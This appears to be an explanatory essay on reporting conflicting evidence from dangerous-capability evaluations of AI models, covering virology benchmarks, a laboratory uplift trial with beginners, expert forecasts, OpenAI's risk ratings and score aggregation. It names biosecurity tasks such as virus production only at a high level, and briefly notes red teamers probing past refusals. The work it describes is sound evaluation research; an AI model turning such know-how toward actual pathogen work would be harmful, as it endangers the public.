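# Single risk scores versus dashboards for reporting conflicting evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

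## What the evidence consists of, and when two results conflict

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a pathogen. AI developers and outside bodies, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, run these tests before a model is released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large multi-author scientific assessment, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations.

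Developers usually run several tests on the same model, and the results do not always agree. A model may do very well on an exam about laboratory technique but make no visible difference to how beginners perform in the laboratory. Whoever reports these findings to a board, a regulator or the public can merge them into one score, present them side by side, or state that they conflict. The choice depends on what each kind of test measures and whether the results actually contradict each other.

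### Benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score every model in the same way, without a human user. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, open questions or longer pieces of work that the model carries out with software tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI models, describes the purpose of benchmarks in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as comparison at scale, over time and across models, which is why most benchmarks run automatically. A benchmark measures the quality of the model's own answers. A score of 80% means that the model got 80% of the tasks right under the test conditions.

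As models improve, benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so high that the benchmarks no longer separate safe from dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight AI companies, found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological tests in recent model documentation. It also found that all of these benchmarks had saturated rapidly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, however, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND found that although many individual tasks had stopped being informative, a set of hard ones still distinguished between models. They also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks with a theoretical link to real-world risk. An average score across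 easy and hard tasks would obscure these differences between tasks.

In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model and judge how much it would help someone cause harm. A virologist or security engineer, for example, asks questions, rephrases them, follows up and tries to get round refusals. The result is the specialists' judgment, even when they express it as a number. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds. They also object that most red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could have acted on it. They add that the reports rarely include a baseline for what the same person could have done with a search engine.

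An uplift trial supplies that baseline. It is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model, normally with random assignment to the two groups. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

If 30 people in 100 complete a task with the model and 10 in 100 complete it without, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made the task possible for people who could not do it before. The flag is less reliable with small groups, because even when none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, since a person in the "human with AI"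 condition may only be passing on the model's output.

An uplift trial measures a change in what people achieve, so it comes closer to the harm than a benchmark does, but its result is narrow. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials, and the recurring point was that a trial estimates the effect of one model, on one population, for one task, at one time. The result also depends on the comparison group, since "without AI" may mean basic internet search in one study and access to human experts in another. A large trial can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model, and rerunning the trial means recruiting new people.

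### Thresholds and indicators

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, all of which use such thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

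A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for a risk, with a threshold that triggers a response. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs each threshold with a required standard of protection. In its invented example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1%.

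Developers tend to describe thresholds in words, as what a model would let somebody do, while an indicator needs a number. Nobody has yet established a secure inference from one to the other. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, draws on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure, how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains before scores can be connected to it. SecureBio, which builds biology benchmarks that all the leading developers have cited, says in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk is an open question.

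Risk depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an evaluation should establish how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a specified harm. A model that explains an experiment clearly may add little for a novice without materials and a good deal for a well-equipped laboratory. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that because biological harm requires physical work, a risky capability is more likely to emerge along a spectrum of uplift than at one clear threshold. A developer that needs a yes-or-no verdict therefore has to choose a threshold itself, and two kinds of evidence may fall on opposite sides of it.

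### Three situations that look like conflict

Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a simple way to approach conflicting results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), she treats AI evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks the two questions she learned to ask of scientific papers: "What did we actually measure? What claims does that support?" For example, naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane provide different kinds of evidence about a person's knowledge of geography. Similarly, if a model spots errors that test-writers have planted in a published protocol, that doesn't show it can help someone work out why an experiment failed.

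Batalis asks her questions of one evaluation at a time. Put to two evaluations together, they separate three situations that are easy to confuse.

Sometimes the results measure different quantities and can both be true. Suppose a model finds 85 of 100 planted errors in written cell-culture protocols, where specialists find 60. Suppose also that 50 beginners try to grow a harmless cell line with the model's help, 50 others try with a search engine, and 20 succeed in each group. The model is better than specialists at finding errors in protocols, but access to it did not help these beginners grow these cells, perhaps because they could not see what had gone wrong and so could not describe it. The results conflict only if someone takes the benchmark result to mean that the model gives beginners expert-level help in the laboratory. CSIS draws this distinction between a study in which nonexperts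 wrote better protocols for recovering a virus and a laboratory trial that found no significant effect on completing the work.

Two uplift trials can also measure different quantities. A harmful project usually has several possible routes, and researchers have to restrict a trial to one or a few to keep it manageable. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. A trial that finds uplift in acquiring materials therefore does not contradict one that finds none in culturing cells.

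In other cases the results measure the same quantity and differ by no more than noise could explain. Suppose two teams run the same trial on the same model, each with 110 participants, the median size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. The table gives invented results for the two trials. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data.

| | Succeed with the model | Succeed without it | Difference | 95% interval |
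|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 11 of 55 (20.0%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | +5.5 points | −8.6 to +19.5 |
| Team B | 7 of 55 (12.7%) | 9 of 55 (16.4%) | −3.6 points | −16.8 to +9.5 |
| Both together | 18 of 110 (16.4%) | 17 of 110 (15.5%) | +0.9 points | −8.8 to +10.6 |

The two results do not yet establish a conflict, although one team found that the model helped and the other found that it hindered. The estimates are 9.1 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is 9.8 points. If the true effect were identical in both trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in three.

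Concluding that the model is harmless would be just as wrong, because the combined interval still reaches 10.6 points, which would be a rise of two thirds on a baseline of about 15%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a non-significant difference supports a claim of safety only after an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond limits the researchers set beforehand. If the teams had set 5 points as the smallest rise that matters, even their pooled data would fail the test. Vaccaro and colleagues would also reverse the usual priorities in planning such studies and guard more against missing a dangerous model than against a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. They ask for samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and regard most existing studies as far too small for that.

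In the remaining case, which is the serious one, the results support opposite answers to the same question about risk. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model raises beginners' success rate on a proxy task by 20 percentage points. Six specialists spend a week with the model, and five of them conclude that it would raise a beginner's chance of success from about 10% to about 50%. A trial then gives the same model to 100 beginners and withholds it from 100 others. Twelve succeed with it and ten without, a difference of 2 points with a 95% interval from −6.7 to +10.7. The panel's estimate of a 40-point increase is well above the developer's threshold, while the trial's estimate is well below it. Sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement, because the trial's interval extends only to about 11 points.

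The specialists and the trial used different methods, but their results still conflict because both concern how much this model raises a beginner's chance of success. The specialists may have forgotten how hard the task is for someone without training. Or the trial may have understated what the model can do, if the participants had little practice with AI tools. An industry researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first and succeed six months later with the same technology. If the specialists had such a practised user in mind, the two results concern different populations and both can be true. Someone has to check this, for instance by rerunning the trial with people trained to use AI tools. Until then, the developer has two conflicting answers to the question its promise depends on.

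Deciding which of the three situations applies therefore often takes judgment, and the people deciding may have a stake in the answer. A company eager to release a model can describe every awkward pair of results as measuring different things, and a critic can present ordinary sampling noise as a scandal. The case of the specialists and the trial is the hardest to report well, and there are four main formats for it. A single score merges the panel's estimate and the trial's result into one number, grade or threshold verdict, using an aggregation rule such as a mean or a maximum. A dashboard shows the two results side by side, or lets the reader expand a merged figure to see the results behind it. A score with its dispersion gives the merged figure and a measure of how far apart the sources are, as distinct from the uncertainty within each source. A disagreement flag is an explicit statement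 by the evaluator, issued under a stated rule, that the panel and the trial conflict.

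## The biology benchmarks and the laboratory trial that disagreed

The best-documented disagreement between benchmarks and an uplift trial concerns virology. In early 2025, AI models began outscoring virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. That summer, researchers gave beginners access to the leading models and asked them to do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Hardly any finished, and beginners who had only the internet did about as well.

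### What the virology benchmark measures

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review, editing and testing on non-experts. About two thirds of those include an image.

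The marking is strict, so even specialists get low scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that respondents must pick out all the true statements from a set of four to ten. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about once in 32 attempts. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the test. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields.

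Later models have scored higher. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, and SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that beat every other model it had tried on the VCT. However, a low score can reflect a model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. On two related tests, SecureBio found that two of the strongest models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions.

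*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers 27 models and eight benchmarks, found that the top models had passed the reported expert scores on the text-only part of the VCT and two others. Earlier tests of hazardous knowledge had mostly covered theory, so there was reason to doubt that a high score meant much in a laboratory. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argued that the VCT, which focuses on practical problems, appeared to answer those doubts.

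### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models.

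The participants then worked alone in an equipped laboratory. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities.

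Hong and colleagues chose five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the end product. Three of the five formed the core: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The primary endpoint, meaning the main outcome that the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

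| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with both a large hindrance and a substantial benefit. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

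The other results lean in favour of the people with models. The largest gap was in cell culture, and it fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding those who attended less loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

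Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran a post-hoc analysis (one chosen after the trial) that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. For the core sequence that participants attempted, access to AI multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right) from 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and this is the estimate given in the abstract. Hong and colleagues infer that the average benefit was probably modest, and that an effect above about 2.6 times is unlikely.

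The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22. The probability that access to models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

One trial therefore produced a ratio below 1, two ratios above 1 with intervals that include 1, and a lead on nearly every intermediate step. These results don't contradict each other, but readers will conclude that the models were useless if they see only the primary endpoint, or that the models clearly helped if they see only the step count.

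### The same generation of models on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues also published their study in February 2026, with a contrary result. They gave beginners biology problems at a computer, with access to either several models or the internet alone. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, under one condition. The problems came from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

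Zhang and colleagues report that beginners were 4.16 times more accurate with models, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and is larger than the ratio between the shares of right answers. The adjusted shares were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is still a large effect, at roughly three and a half times as many right answers. On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts averaged 22.2%. That comparison somewhat favors the beginners, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

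The exception among the eight is a long virology design task, on which people scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect they made the task easier for everyone by handing out the key scientific paper, which participants then only had to interpret. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If they are right about the paper, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from models helping people find the right source, and the uplift shrinks when the comparison group already has that source.

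One study measured the quality of answers and the other measured the completion of laboratory work, so the results conflict only when someone uses both to answer the same question about risk. Zhang and colleagues write that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge" (tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down). Hong and colleagues conclude that models from the same period did not substantially increase beginners' completion of complex procedures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only digital tasks and that the effect in a laboratory is an open question, but anyone reporting on risk has to address that question now.

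### What forecasters had expected

The trial surprised people who knew the field. For the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the primary endpoint before they saw the result. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The others were 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median predictions were:

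| Group | Success with internet only | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists were the furthest off, mainly because they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed at all. They were closer on the relative benefit of the models. Their two medians imply an increase of about a third, close to the post-hoc estimate for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A sample of 17 virologists is too small for strong conclusions, but it shows that a forecaster can misjudge the difficulty of a task and the contribution of AI separately.

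Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

The surprising result moved few of the forecasters because they recognized that beginners' laboratory skill is only one part of the path to an outbreak. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median outbreak estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

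The forecasters' estimates also differed from one another far more than they shifted in response to the trial. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed notably in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some of the new agreement may reflect people moving towards the group.

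### Why the results diverged

The need for hands-on skill seems to explain only part of the disagreement between the benchmarks and the trial. A model can describe how to handle cells but cannot handle them, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge. The models also seemed to help most with this task. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right components and a suitable way to join them, a problem that people can solve at a computer.

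The models often gave bad advice on that problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed in the chat transcripts that models frequently recommended the wrong materials. A closer analysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), followed in November 2026. Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials for the task, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded, which made it look as though most had failed because they lacked practical skill.

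Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several components at once, with the right ones among them, so they checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong components, and four more had the right components but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, of whom 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper figure because nobody can know how the others would have done with a sound plan.

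The reanalysis weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill alone held people back, but it explains less about the comparison between the groups. People with only the internet also did badly at assembling DNA, though slightly more of them succeeded than people who had a model. Bad advice can explain why the models' users had no advantage on this task, but the task was evidently hard without any advice from a model too.

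The finding is a problem for benchmarks because the errors occurred in the part of the work that benchmarks are meant to cover. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a harder set of biology tests, notes that models had surpassed human performance on an older set of questions about the same kind of DNA work, though it repeats earlier caveats about how the humans were tested. Hong and colleagues had picked their models partly for their scores on such questions, but high scores did not guarantee good advice to a beginner facing a related problem in a laboratory.

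Part of the reason may be the questions people ask. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the context a model needs. A beginner may leave out something important or fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49.2% alone, while beginners using models scored 25.3%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse with poorly written prompts than the 2026 models do.

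However, people in the laboratory trial who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells. That comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and someone whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include images.

Some of the uncertainty also comes from the trial's low statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So it could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it would probably have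 detected an effect as large as the one on computer tasks.

Participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between the results. Their age does matter when applying the trial's result to today's models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and they expect that future trials could show greater uplift.

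Newer models still make mistakes in this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for complete experimental designs, reports that the strongest model it tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each, the model failed to solve 14 of the 50 tasks that called for a full protocol. The models tested could handle many of the individual operations but often could not combine them into a working plan. They rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that an expert still needs to check the results. These tasks are more demanding than the simplified one in the trial, so a model could fail many of them and still have given the trial's participants better advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises the related concern that benchmarks built around images selected for scientific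 papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

Software development offers a partial parallel. Models were already doing well on coding benchmarks in 2025, when METR ran a trial that let 16 experienced programmers use AI tools on a random half of their tasks. The programmers expected the tools to save them time, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use them. In early 2026, METR reported that newer tools probably did speed developers up, but it could no longer measure by how much, partly because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One generation of tools had made the earlier result out of date, and the trial became harder to repeat as the tools improved.

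### How much weight the trial deserves

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the evidence on biological risk in four tiers. From weakest to strongest, they are theoretical arguments; tests of the model itself, including benchmarks and questioning by experts; uplift studies in real laboratories; and actual incidents and near misses. The laboratory trial outweighs the VCT on this ranking, even though SecureBio helped build the VCT.

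SecureBio does not go so far as to say that the higher-tier result should always prevail when two results conflict. A trial can produce a false negative if it has too few participants, runs for too short a time or sets a task of the wrong difficulty. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, SecureBio regards a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm.

SecureBio considers benchmarks most useful for ruling out abilities. If a model does badly on a test even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, they can be more confident that it lacks the ability being tested. This requires low scores, and the leading models passed the expert average on the VCT in 2025.

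Righetti also ranks the trial above the other evidence, but by a slightly smaller margin. He writes for METR that results like his may be "first among equals" but cannot be the sole basis for judging risk if they understate what models can do in the real world. He says they might do so because many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and because outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. He still thinks the trial shows that the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He also values it for establishing how beginners perform without AI. Experts had disagreed about this, and knowing it makes any later result easier to interpret.

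Righetti adds that the trial directly addressed only the danger of a beginner doing laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that beginners are probably the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts sooner and that help matters more to the gravest risks. If that is right, even a flawless trial of beginners could deserve little weight in an assessment of those risks. Righetti agrees that studies of experts are essential, but expects them to be harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

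A negative result also becomes less informative over time. A reader replying to SecureBio's post pointed out that if one model gives people real uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. A lack of uplift from one model does not imply the same for its successor, so the finding of no significant benefit in mid-2025 provides little evidence about a model released a year later. Righetti counts four new frontier models released during his trial.

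SecureBio and Righetti would therefore use occasional trials to check the benchmarks that evaluators can run on every model. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how people perform in a laboratory. If evaluators find in a trial's records that a model led participants into a particular mistake, they can test whether the next model makes it too. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is an early attempt at this kind of comparison.

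SecureBio and Righetti disagree about the main obstacle to running large trials. SecureBio emphasizes cost, which it puts at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a benchmark and millions for a trial with enough participants. Righetti thinks cost matters less than finding people who can run such a trial well. He compares the laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He would like large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. He restricts the proposal to releases that a developer can to some degree reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial raises concern, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

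## The case for a single score

A developer whose model scores high on a benchmark but does poorly in a laboratory trial still has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research, use by the company's employees and use by the public. A model must pass a safety review to advance, so each review ends with the model either moving to the next stage or staying where it is, however much the evidence conflicts.

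Somebody therefore always combines the evidence. If the evaluators don't, an executive or a board member will do it privately, and nobody else can check how much weight they gave the trial. With a published formula, critics can redo the calculation, change a weight to see whether the answer changes, and compare one model with the next. If the developer commits to the formula before testing, it can't later give an awkward result less weight. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum about OpenAI's first safety framework, welcomes this kind of commitment, arguing that deployment and development should depend on assessment results "in a prespecified way".

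### Setting thresholds before training

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, details how a developer could make such a commitment. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably as the yearly probability of a given amount of harm. The paper's model is aviation, where American regulators require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

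The developer then pairs each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. A control indicator might be how many times a month users get round the model's refusals. The risk tolerance, the capability level and the strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. If the developer can't make the safeguards strong enough for a model's capability level, it has to stop development until it can.

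Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company close to a release date is under commercial pressure to compromise. They also suggest asking specialists in advance what a test result would mean. For example, a panel could estimate which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A benchmark made of those tasks would have a stated connection to harm, and evaluators would have less room to argue about what the scores meant.

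Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods make it hard to establish such connections. They do recommend a single number for safeguards, a control indicator that sums up the combined effect of several protections. They give no rule for a model that crosses the threshold on one indicator of a risk and falls far short on another. Since each threshold triggers its own response, a developer that tied a benchmark, a trial and a red-team rating to the same safeguard would in effect act on the highest of the three.

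### OpenAI's overall rating

OpenAI used a rule of this kind from 2023 to 2025, though for different risks. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below.

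OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* gives the model an overall risk rating equal to its highest rating in any category. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, recommended rating GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else, which made it Medium overall. An average would have been much closer to Low.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, its commitments took effect when any one category worsened. OpenAI reasoned that capabilities in different areas may not improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them to rise would be less safe. This is a good argument for taking the maximum across different risks, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it is bad at hacking.

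The argument is weaker when the evidence conflicts about one risk. Different ratings for two categories can both be right, because a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in cybersecurity. But if a benchmark and a trial lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has crossed the same biological threshold, at least one result must be wrong. OpenAI's formula applied only after the panel had graded the evidence in each category. The 2023 framework described each grade in words and left the grading to people.

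GPT-4o's persuasion rating shows how much could depend on that step. OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The model was no more persuasive in aggregate, but it did better in three of the twelve comparisons. Under thresholds that OpenAI had registered beforehand, the model's text narrowly reached Medium. Its voice was rated Low, because its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. The overall rating therefore depended on the model's text, for which the evidence was mixed.

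The overall rating also made comparisons between models crude. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rated o3-mini Medium overall before safeguards, the same as GPT-4o. But o3-mini was Medium in three categories, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while GPT-4o was borderline Medium in one. The overall rating was the highest category rating, so it couldn't show this difference.

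In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium grades because the company had not used them in its operations. OpenAI now decides separately for each of three categories whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Capabilities Report has replaced the old scorecard, while a separate Safeguards Report covers the protections.

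Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and then starts its evaluation with those tests. If the model stays below those levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed. The group can also declare that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. It bases its decision on the test results and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

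OpenAI thus gave up the overall rating but kept a single verdict for each risk, such as the Critical level it gave Astra for cybersecurity in September 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the rules may change again.

None of these documents defends a single score for reporting conflicting evidence about one risk. OpenAI defended acting on the worst category, and Campos and colleagues defended setting thresholds in advance. Both arguments support a single score, but neither settles which formula should produce it.

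### Turning three results into one

To construct a score, evaluators normalise the results (put them on a common scale), give each result a weight, and then apply an aggregation rule.

Suppose a developer runs three tests on each of two models and chooses a threshold for each test. Dividing each result by its threshold puts all the results on one scale, where 1.0 means the model has reached the threshold. The figures are invented, and the normalised values are in brackets.

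| Test | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% of answers correct | 76% (0.95) | 44% (0.55) |
| Uplift trial | 20-point rise in success rate | 3 points (0.15) | 11 points (0.55) |
| Expert red team | Rating of 8 out of 10 | 4.4 (0.55) | 4.4 (0.55) |

Normalising already involves a judgment about risk. It equates getting three quarters of the way to the benchmark threshold with producing three quarters of the worrying rise in a trial, though nobody may have shown that the two are equally dangerous. The normalised scores also depend on where the developer sets the thresholds. If the benchmark threshold had been 70%, model A's 76% would have become 1.09, putting it over the threshold.

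The weights matter most when the results disagree. With equal weights, models A and B both average 0.55. If the trial counts for half and the other two tests for a quarter each, A falls to 0.45. If the benchmark counts for half instead, A rises to 0.65. B stays at 0.55 under any weights because its three results are identical. The developer could make A look safer or more dangerous than B just by changing the weights, which is a good reason to set them before testing.

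The aggregation rule can make an even larger difference. The table shows the same results combined under four rules, with equal weights where a rule uses weights.

| Aggregation rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Log-sum-exp (setting 0.20) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.55 |

None of the scores reaches 1.0, so a report that gave only the verdict would describe both models as below the threshold under every rule. But model A appears much closer to the threshold under some rules than under others.

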